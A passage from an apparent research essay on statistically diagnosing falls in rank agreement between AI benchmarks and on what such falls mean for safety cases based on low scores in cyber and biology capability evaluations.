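max over k of (k/√n) × |tau over the first k observations − tau over all n|,

and a large value counts against a constant tau. Its critical values hold for long series, and benchmark scores rise over time, so an evaluator would first have to remove the trend.

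### Falls that turn up by chance

An analyst who checks many benchmark pairs will find some falls in rank agreement even if nothing has changed. If the true tau stays at 0.71 but is estimated on two separate panels of ten models, a drop at least as large as the one from 0.71 to 0.45 occurs about 15% of the time. Checking 20 unrelated pairs should therefore turn up about three such drops, and a paper that reports only the largest will look like convincing evidence of decoupling.

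The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. At the 0.05 level, each of 20 pairs needs a p-value below 0.0025. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* favours this correction for a related problem, where someone picks the best of many models and hides the search. Its reason is that the correction requires no assumption about how the results are correlated, which also matters for benchmark pairs because they share models and tests. *An Extreme-Value Approach for Testing the Equality of Large U-Statistic Based Correlation* (2015) instead tests whether two whole tables of Kendall's taus are equal. Either way, the count must include the pairs that the analyst tried and did not report.

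### Noise and unsaturated items

If the fall is larger than sampling error would explain, the evaluator can compare it with the self-agreement ceiling in each panel. A low ceiling points to noise. *Ranking Under Uncertainty* (2012) gives a formula that shows how low it can get. For normally distributed scores, it implies that the expected tau between a noisy ranking and the true one is

tau = (2/π) × arctan(true spread / noise).

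For a tau of 0.9, the true spread must be more than six times the noise.

The second sample of questions should not overlap with the first. *Benchmark^2* defines a "stability score" as the average tau between 100 bootstrap samples of one benchmark. But all those samples come from the same questions, so they share any luck in the original set. If a benchmark has a reliability of 0.30, two full-size bootstrap samples of it would correlate at about 0.59.

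Zhu checks for a ceiling effect by calculating the share of frontier models that score within a fixed distance of the maximum. With a distance of five percentage points, three of his benchmarks saturated during the period he studied. Krakauer uses the standard deviation of scores among models released at about the same time, which also detects clustering well below the maximum.

The evaluator can then recalculate tau on questions that still separate the models. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), which compares how similarly two models behave across questions, keeps only questions with average success rates between 25% and 75%. Ideally, the evaluator uses a separate group of models to choose the questions, because the selection may otherwise fit chance patterns in the panel's results. In most of its experiments, *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* used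 300 models to choose questions and another 50 to test the choice.

### Patterns in the disagreements

A fall that survives these checks should leave traces in which models swapped places. Amin's line is

GPQA Diamond = 0.513 × SWE-bench Verified + 46.4.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's science score is 6.6 points above the fitted line, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's is 13.1 points below it. To judge whether such gaps are unusual, Amin refitted the line leaving out one company at a time and used it to predict the scores of that company's models. The average error was about 9 points, so a 6.6-point gap is not unusual.

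When a developer's models rank high on some benchmarks and low on others, the cause could be unequal preparation or a real difference in abilities. Evaluators with access to the weights can give all the models equal fine-tuning, which can help to tell the two apart. Otherwise, the best clue is whether the pattern follows the test's format or its subject. If a developer's models do well on multiple-choice science questions but not on written ones, unequal preparation is the more likely cause.

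Psychologists study a closely related problem under the name measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), which argues against judging AI with tests made for people, gives the definition: among test-takers with equal true ability, the distribution of scores must be the same in every group. Here the groups could be older and newer models. Researchers usually write each score as an intercept, plus a loading times the ability, plus noise, and then require more and more of these parts to be equal across groups. *The competent Computational Thinking test (cCTt)* (2023) applies the sequence to boys and girls who took a school test:

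1. Configural invariance: the same items measure the same factors in both groups.
2. Metric invariance: the loadings are equal too.
3. Scalar invariance: the intercepts are equal too.
4. Strict invariance: the noise variances are equal too.

Invariance fails at the first step where the added requirement makes the fit significantly worse. For benchmarks, that step would be a clue to why rank agreement fell. A narrower range of ability need not break invariance at any of the four steps. Training for the test adds points at every level of ability, so it raises the trained models' intercept. A ceiling lowers the loading among strong models. If abilities have separated, the factor model would need an extra factor.

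*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) reports no known systematic use of measurement invariance on language-model benchmarks, so evaluators have little practical experience to draw on. It also notes that the standard test of single items requires groups matched on ability, which is hard to define when a test's language affects performance. Matching older and newer models is similarly hard, because their abilities may have separated, leaving no single ability on which to match them. The paper instead checks whether ranking a benchmark's items by properties such as difficulty gives the same order in every language. An evaluator could likewise check whether the questions that were hardest for older models are still the hardest for newer ones.

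Anyone who looks through enough reversals will find some pattern, so the final test is whether the pattern holds for models that didn't exist when the analyst proposed it. Amin froze the line in March 2026 and published dated predictions with criteria for passing and failing. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) picks a small set of benchmarks and tests whether they still work for models released afterwards. A prediction that one developer's next models will all lie above the line needs at least five models, because four would all do so by luck one time in 16.

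### What each cause predicts

The table starts with the second step because the first, fixing the versions and settings, rules out a change of protocol but none of the five causes below.

| Step | Small panel | Narrow range | Ceiling | Unequal preparation | Real separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched panels | Tau moves unpredictably | Fall disappears | Fall mostly remains | Fall remains | Fall remains |
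| Interval on the change | Includes zero | Excludes zero before matching, if the panels are large enough | Excludes zero, if the panels are large enough | Same | Same |
| Self-agreement ceiling | No steady change | Lower on both benchmarks | Lower on the saturated benchmark | Still high | Still high |
| Harder or unsaturated items | No steady change | Partial recovery if there are more items | Agreement recovers | No recovery in the same format | No recovery |
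| Pattern of disagreements | None | Mostly between close models | Mostly between models near the maximum | By developer and test format; fades after equal fine-tuning | By type of task, across formats; survives equal fine-tuning |
| Later models | Fall does not recur | Fall recurs only in narrow panels | Fall grows as scores rise | Pattern fades if every developer prepares | Pattern recurs |

The evaluator has to examine the pattern to tell the last two causes apart, and even then may not be able to for commercial models that outsiders cannot fine-tune. Several causes can also act together. For example, a panel of frontier models is usually small and narrow, and often close to a ceiling.

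### A rule fixed in advance

An analyst with so many checks to choose from could keep trying them until one gave the desired answer, unless the rule was fixed beforehand. Bommarito (September 2026) fixed the rule beforehand for *SHELF*, a benchmark of library-cataloguing tasks on documents written by language models. Its rankings might differ from those on human-written text, so Bommarito compared how 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, ranked on SHELF, on passages from Project Gutenberg books and on real catalogue records.

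Bommarito used four kinds of task on subject labels and wrote down the criterion for agreement before running three of them. At least three of the four kinds had to show a Spearman correlation of at least 0.6 with both collections, with the lower end of the 95% interval above zero. The intervals came from 2,000 resamples of the models, to test whether the order would hold for a different panel.

All eight comparisons passed, with correlations from 0.765 to 0.950. They passed again without the three weakest models, a check on range, although the lowest correlation fell to 0.655, with an interval of 0.22 to 0.93. Bommarito notes that the four kinds of task reuse the same documents and labels, so their results are not independent confirmations. He also knew the result for the fourth kind, classification, when he set the rule. The requirement about the lower end of the interval is easy to meet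 with 24 models, since nearly any correlation of 0.6 will meet it. It only starts to matter with about a dozen models or fewer.

An early result shows why such a requirement is useful. Bommarito also compared two tasks on the same SHELF documents, an easy one with 21 subjects and a hard one with 133 genres. The correlation was 0.450 among the first nine models to finish, all of them small, and its interval included zero. It rose to 0.815 when all 24 models were included. An analyst who had stopped at nine might have concluded that the two tasks measured different abilities.

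SHELF also includes a good test of a suspected artefact. Many documents contain the words of their own labels, which might favour some models. Bommarito deleted those words and, as a control, deleted the same number of random words from another version. Deleting the label words lowered the average score by 3.4 points, while the random deletions had almost no effect, so the label words had made the task easier. But the ranking barely changed (a correlation of 0.987 with the original), so they had done little to favour some models over others.

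SHELF's rule is for showing agreement. A rule for showing a fall needs a minimum size that would matter, say 0.15. The evaluator concludes that agreement has fallen if the whole interval for the fall is above zero, and that it has held up if the whole interval is below 0.15. If both are true, which can happen when a small fall is estimated precisely, agreement has fallen by too little to matter. If neither is true, the data don't settle the question. The rule has to apply to near misses too. *One Capability or Many?* had specified that adjusting for release date should lower the first factor's share by at least 15 points. The share fell by 14.9 points, and the paper counts that as a failure.

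### A fall from 0.71 to 0.45

Suppose a proxy with 100 questions had a tau of 0.71 with a trusted benchmark over ten models in 2025, and 0.45 over ten other models in 2026. (These data are invented, and each tau is an average over five runs of the proxy.) The two benchmarks put about six more of the 45 pairs of models in opposite orders in 2026 than in 2025.

The versions and settings are the same, but the panels differ. The 2025 models came out over three years and their proxy scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, compared with nine months and 9 points for the 2026 models. No model is near the proxy's maximum. The range-restriction formula predicts a tau of 0.56 for the 2026 panel, so the narrower range alone could explain 0.15 of the 0.26 drop.

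The separate 95% intervals are 0.34 to 0.89 for 2025 and −0.04 to 0.77 for 2026. The first tau is significantly above zero and the second isn't, which proves nothing about the change. The cocor package includes a method for combining two such intervals into one for the difference. If t₁ and t₂ are the two taus, with intervals from l₁ to u₁ and from l₂ to u₂, the ends are

lower = t₁ − t₂ − √((t₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − t₂)²)

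upper = t₁ − t₂ + √((u₁ − t₁)² + (t₂ − l₂)²).

For tau, this gives a fall of 0.26, with an interval from −0.22 (a rise) to 0.79 and a p-value of about 0.29. If three of the ten models had been on both panels, the p-value would be about 0.21.

The evaluator could stop here, but the remaining steps show what to do next. Splitting the proxy into halves gives a reliability of 0.90 for the 2025 models and 0.72 for the 2026 models. A second set of 100 questions would therefore agree with the first at a tau of about 0.71 for the 2025 models and 0.51 for the 2026 models. The observed 2026 tau of 0.45 is lower by only one or two reversed pairs of models.

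Next, the evaluator writes 300 more questions of the same kind. If the benchmarks are still related as before, tau over the 2026 models should rise to about 0.60. It rises to 0.53, and the gap is equivalent to fewer than two reversals.

Eight of the roughly 11 remaining reversals pair one of a single developer's three models with one of the other seven models, and the proxy ranks the developer's model higher each time. Of the 120 ways to choose three models from the ten, 14 (12%) give at least eight such reversals. The pattern isn't yet evidence of anything, but it is worth testing on that developer's next five models.

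| Conclusion | Does it survive? |
|---|---|
| The proxy ordered these ten models less accurately than the earlier ten | Yes, as a description of the two panels |
| The 100-question proxy is a poor guide to choosing between similar 2026 models | Yes |
| Range and noise could account for most of the fall | Yes |
| Agreement has fallen among models in general | Not shown |
| The two abilities have separated | Not shown |
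| The two abilities have not separated | Not shown, since the interval includes a very large fall |

A fall between the same two values of tau would be barely significant with about 25 models in each panel. The evaluator would need about 46 in each for an 80% chance of detecting a fall of this size.

### Whether the corrections explain too much

Someone who has to choose between this year's models may object that this procedure can be used to explain away a real failure. The proxy did rank more pairs incorrectly, and every correction raises the estimated agreement. An analyst can also raise the corrected value by choosing a wider reference panel or a lower estimate of reliability. And with ten models, the interval will nearly always include zero, so people would continue to trust a failed proxy for years.

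Deutsch and colleagues compared two sets of human ratings for summaries of the same collection of news articles. One set deliberately mixed summaries with high and low metric scores, and the other used summaries chosen at random. Metrics generally agreed better with human ratings on the mixed set, which they suspect is easier to score and less like real use. Similarly, an evaluator who corrects rank agreement to estimate what it would be across a wide range of models may be measuring the proxy's performance on an easier problem than the one users have. Adjusting for release date carries a similar risk, and *One Capability or Many?* acknowledges that the trend it removes contains real progress. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that model size should inform estimates of capability, so treating size purely as a nuisance variable could remove some of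 what the evaluator wants to measure.

Corrections can also count the same loss of agreement twice. A narrower panel lowers the proxy's reliability, because the true differences shrink while the noise stays the same. In the invented case, the range formula predicts 0.56, and then applying the full correction for lost reliability gives 0.49. If developers' release schedules rather than proxy scores determined which models were on the panel, the correct figure is about 0.51. The double correction would therefore understate how far the observed 0.45 falls below the expected value.

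A correction can only help explain why rank agreement fell. Whether to keep using the proxy depends on the uncorrected tau for the models people are choosing between now, so an evaluator should always report it. The cause matters for deciding what to do about the fall. Adding questions will help if the problem is noise, but not if the abilities have separated.

The corrections can also be tested with new data. If noise caused the fall, tau should recover by a calculable amount when the evaluator adds questions. If a narrow range of models caused it, tau should recover on a wider panel. A recovery well short of the prediction on large panels is better evidence of real decoupling than the original drop. Calculating a corrected correlation from existing data on the same ten models does not test either explanation. If the interval for the change in tau includes both zero and a large fall, it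 gives no reason to trust the proxy.

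## When the proxy stands in for a dangerous capability

Developers sometimes argue that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and so can't do serious harm, because it scores low on an easy-to-run proxy test of that skill. This argument is sound only if there is a known relation between a model's proxy score and the harm someone could do with that model, and if the relation holds for the model they want to release. Showing that two benchmarks rank models alike is not enough to establish this.

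### The argument from a low score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out the argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Theirs is an inability argument, which claims that the model couldn't do the harm even without safeguards. It has three steps:

1. **Risk models.** The developer describes who might cause harm, how, and to what. For example, someone with technical training but no security experience might use the model to attack critical infrastructure. The developer starts with the scenarios that demand the least skill.
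2. **Proxy tasks.** The developer replaces the real attack with tasks that a computer can score. These are often capture-the-flag challenges, where a model must find a weakness in a small test system and retrieve a hidden string.
3. **Evaluation.** The developer runs the model on those tasks, alone or with human help, and shows that it doesn't raise the person to the next level of skill, that of a security apprentice.

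When tasks stand in for real attacks, the results show only how a model performs on a test. Goemans and colleagues therefore add the claim that the tasks and test conditions represent real attacks. Developers would support this claim with expert opinion or baseline experiments. Goemans and colleagues also want developers to write down the ways the argument could fail and a procedure for revising it when circumstances change.

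Starting with the easiest scenarios is reasonable if a model that fails those would also fail harder ones. That holds as long as capabilities rise together. If they no longer do, a model could fail an easy scenario and still be useful in a harder one that needs different skills.

A proxy can help show that a model lacks a dangerous capability even if its correlation with the trusted benchmark is weak. Suppose that completing a network attack requires the ability to exploit individual vulnerabilities, which the proxy tests. A model without that ability will fail at the whole attack, while models that have it may succeed or fail for other reasons. Tau could then be modest because models with high proxy scores are in no particular order on the trusted benchmark, but a low proxy score would still be good evidence of inability. However, a human accomplice or another program may supply the missing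 skill.

### Order and level

Tau depends only on order, so it doesn't change if every model's trusted score rises by the same amount. Suppose that a trusted score of 30 is the level of concern (all the figures here are invented):

| Generation | Proxy scores | Trusted scores | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 10, 15, 20, 25 | 1 |
| Newer | 26, 36, 46, 56 | 28, 33, 38, 43 | 1 |

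Among the older models, the trusted score is half the proxy score, so a developer might reasonably treat any model below 60 on the proxy as safe. All four newer models score below 60, but three of them are above the level of concern. At any given proxy score, the newer generation scores 15 points higher on the trusted test, yet tau is still 1 within each generation.

Tau over all eight models would be 0.57, which is a useful warning, but it works only because the generations overlap on the proxy. If the newer models had all scored between 51 and 59, tau over all eight would also be 1.

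The token budget for a test can cause this kind of shift. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with far larger token budgets than usual, in most cases ten to a thousand times larger. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed small budget may understate the capability of each new generation by more than the last. An older and a newer model could therefore have similar scores on a small-budget proxy but differ greatly in what a well-funded attacker could get from them.

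Tau can also fall when nothing relevant to safety has changed. If four models have trusted scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the proxy ranks them in reverse, tau is −1, but all four are far below the level of concern, 30. Tau could be just as low for four models that all score above 90. Only errors that put a model on the wrong side of the level of concern matter to the argument, and tau gives those no extra weight.

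A shift in level is also easier to detect than a fall in tau. Suppose ten older models lie around a fitted line with a standard deviation of 4 points. A new model near the middle of their range should then be less than about 8 points above the line, with 95% confidence, so one that is 15 points above it is clearly an outlier. This first check needs only one new model with a reliable trusted score, whereas ten models are barely enough to estimate tau.

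The developer can use the same 8 points as a safety margin by lowering the proxy cut-off from 60 to about 44, where the line plus the margin reaches 30. The lower cut-off protects against ordinary scatter but not against the shift, because a newer model at 44 on the proxy would have a trusted score of 37.

### Biology: one trial and no ranking

The usual proxies in biology are written tests of knowledge and troubleshooting laboratory procedures, and leading models outperform experts on several of them. The trusted result would be uplift, which is how much access to a model improves people's success in a real laboratory.

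*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public randomized trial of this question. The trial included 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on harmless tasks that require some of the same skills as dangerous work. The main outcome was whether they completed a core sequence of three tasks.

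Four people with language models completed it (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). The ratio is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the success rate by three quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

The trial was too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to finish. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The language-model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages they tracked, although those stages are not independent.

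Hong and colleagues conclude that strong results on written tests may overstate a model's usefulness in the laboratory. The trial is evidence against a very large effect on novices in mid-2025, such as a fivefold rise in success, but only weak evidence that there was no effect. They warn against using the trial to estimate the worst case.

The trial produced one uplift result for all the models together, because participants could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, switch between them, and use new ones released during the study. With only one result, nobody can compute a rank correlation between written test scores and uplift. The trial also can't show whether a low score means little uplift, because the researchers picked the three developers' models for their high scores.

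A trial that ranked models would have to be much larger. If 5% of people completed the task with one model and 10% with another, researchers would need roughly 430 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so a trial of ten models would need more than 4,000 people.

Some developers run cheaper trials that compare particular models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices wrote a plan for a dangerous biological task with help from either the company's new model, Beam, or a rival, Kimi K3. Evaluators then scored the plans against 14 indicators. With only two models to rank, tau could only be 1 or −1 unless they tied. The trial is also a proxy, because the participants did no laboratory work. Reflection treats it as one piece of evidence about biological risk and is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

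The relation between score and harm in biology also depends on who is using the model, so a proxy cut-off that is safe for novices may be too high for a trained team. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that lone actors mainly gain information and are still held back by a lack of practical skill, while organised groups can combine that information with people and equipment they already have. States may gain less in relative terms, but a small gain could matter more for them. The paper recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user, and it warns against directly comparing estimates from written tests with those from laboratories.

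The uplift at a given benchmark score could also rise as people become more practised with language models, even if no developer released anything new. In the trial, novices often failed to get accurate answers from the models for one of the core tasks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next.

### Cyber: ten models and one range

Cyber evaluators can test for dangerous capability more directly, because a model can attempt a whole simulated attack by itself. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on narrow tasks, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first access to full control of a corporate network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

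In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model succeeded on expert-level challenges 73% of the time. It was also the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps on the range, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and solved a second range that the earlier version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

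The April post includes range results for nine models, but two of them had a tenth of the full token budget, which leaves seven. GPT-5.5 and two open-weight models bring the total to ten by July. All ten have also taken narrow tasks, so AISI could calculate a rank correlation, although the posts show most of the averages only in charts. With only ten models, the estimate would be very imprecise, and testing for a fall in correlation would require splitting them into two groups of five. The trusted score would also come from a single range.

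The published figures for three models settle little, because their rank agreement depends on which figures are used. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives expert-level scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. At that time, GPT-5.5 had completed the cyber range The Last Ones twice in ten attempts, Mythos Preview three times and GPT-5.4 never. The top two models swap places between the two measures, so tau is 0.33. AISI later reported three completions for GPT-5.5, which ties the top two on the range and gives a tau-b of 0.82. Using GPT-5.5's original two completions and Mythos Preview's April score of 73% gives a tau of 1, though the April score may come from a different set of tasks.

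None of this affects an inability argument, because both of the top models can complete the attack. Developers of frontier models can no longer rely on easy challenges either. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, every current frontier model has solved all the basic tasks since at least February 2026. The harder narrow tasks are also close to saturation. Mythos Preview always solved the six longest ones within a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 always solved five of them within that limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed it.

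The clearest sign of a shift in level comes from the open-weight models. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models:

| Open-weight model | Similar on narrow tasks to | Result on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

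Both models got less far on the range than their narrow scores suggested, so a rule based on closed models would overestimate the danger from these two. AISI treats the range comparison as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they lacked persistence over a long task. It also made no special effort to maximise their performance. If persistence was the obstacle, anyone with the weights could try to remove it by improving the software around the model or training the model further.

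Failure on the range is also limited evidence of inability. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten about 60% of the time, but an attacker who made 50 attempts with it would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested AI systems on another set of simulated networks, also found that results varied widely between runs.

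Success on The Last Ones, one of AISI's cyber ranges, doesn't show that a model could attack a well-defended company. These ranges have no active defenders and don't penalise a model for setting off alerts. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that models have outgrown such settings and that tests now need people who detect and counter the attack. Those tests cost more, and their results depend on how good the defenders are. The Last Ones is therefore a trusted benchmark only in comparison with capture-the-flag challenges, and is itself a proxy for real attacks.

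### Evidence from solved tasks

When a proxy saturates, the transcripts of the models' attempts may still contain information that the scores no longer provide. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by simulating saturation with existing models and benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The researchers grouped models by half-year of release and used each group to predict the capabilities of the next. They called a question saturated if the three strongest models in the earlier group all answered it correctly.

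For each newer model, a language model judge compared the model's solutions to saturated questions in pairs with solutions from earlier models, whose capabilities the researchers already knew. The judge was given only correct solutions. The researchers used these comparisons to predict how well the newer model would do on the harder questions, then checked the prediction.

Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline using only the saturated scores. That is a 5.3-fold reduction, although the typical error (the square root of these figures) fell only about 2.3-fold. The baseline is also easy to beat because every newer model has a perfect score on the saturated questions, so it predicts the earlier group's average capability for all of them, and new models are usually better than that. A baseline that extrapolated the trend would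 have been harder to beat.

The advantage was statistically significant in coding and cybersecurity but not in science or mathematics. In tests on earlier periods, the judges did no better than the baseline in four of ten cases in those two subjects.

The worst failure was with the first reasoning models, in early 2025. Judges that used late-2024 models as their reference underestimated the reasoning models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the study's scale. If that is the usual logistic scale with a slope of 1, an error of 2.5 units would turn a true 50% chance of solving a problem into a predicted 8%. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period. Hiding the reasoning text from the judges removed only about half the error.

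Errors in this direction are the dangerous ones for an inability argument. The relation between how models solved easy problems and what they could do on hard ones had changed for a whole class of models at once, just as their abilities jumped. Transcripts can give an evaluator a reason to investigate a model whose scores look unremarkable. They are much weaker evidence that a new kind of model is safe, especially since the study predicted scores on harder questions, not harm.

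### Acting when the cause is unclear

If a proxy's agreement with the trusted benchmark has fallen and the evaluator can't tell whether the fall is an artefact, a new model's low proxy score is weaker evidence that the model lacks the dangerous capability, but this doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

The decision depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the model is above the level of concern, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed danger. Treating the model as dangerous has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and treating it as safe has an expected cost of pM. Caution is the cheaper choice when

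p > F / (F + M).

If a missed danger would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, caution is better whenever p exceeds about 2%. If it would be five times as bad, the threshold is 17%. Neither threshold depends on whether the fall in tau is statistically significant.

Uncertainty about why rank agreement fell affects p, the probability that this model is above the level of concern. Suppose the evaluator thinks there is an 80% chance that the fall is an artefact and a 20% chance that the link between the tests has really changed. If the probability that the model is above the level of concern is 1% in the first case and 30% in the second, then p = 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30, or 6.8%. Almost all of this comes from the possibility that the link has changed. Working through the diagnostic steps is worthwhile here because showing that the fall is an artefact would lower p to 1%, which could change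 the decision.

Goemans and colleagues use a qualitative threshold for risk because they think evaluators can't yet measure numerical ones reliably. No one knows M either, so one could object that an evaluator can get any answer by choosing it. Evaluators can avoid that choice by reporting the value of M at which the decision changes. At a p of 6.8%, treating the model as safe makes sense only if a missed danger would be less than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm. People can debate whether that is plausible without agreeing on an exact value of M. The value of p is still a judgement and deserves the same scrutiny.

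A fall in tau justifies running a better test, but by itself it is a poor reason to block a model, because chance alone can produce a large drop on small panels. False alarms delay useful models, including ones that defenders would use to find and fix weaknesses, and people start to ignore an evaluator who raises too many.

In cybersecurity the better test is affordable. By AISI's figures, one full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts at the highest price would cost about $850. Bringing the upper limit on a model's success rate below 5% would take 59 consecutive failures, or about $5,000 at that price. This is little compared with the cost of a serious mistake, so once a range exists, there's rarely a good reason to base a release decision on capture-the-flag scores alone.

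There is no such shortcut in biology, where a laboratory trial takes months and may still be inconclusive. Until there are results, a developer can stop arguing that the model lacks the dangerous capability and argue instead that safeguards would prevent the harm. For example, it could limit access to a small group and monitor how they use the model, then widen access later if the evidence is reassuring.

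That option mostly disappears with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies. A missed danger then does more harm, so caution becomes the better choice at a lower p. The evaluator also has to estimate what the model could do after others have adapted it, so a low score for the model as released is particularly weak support for an inability argument.
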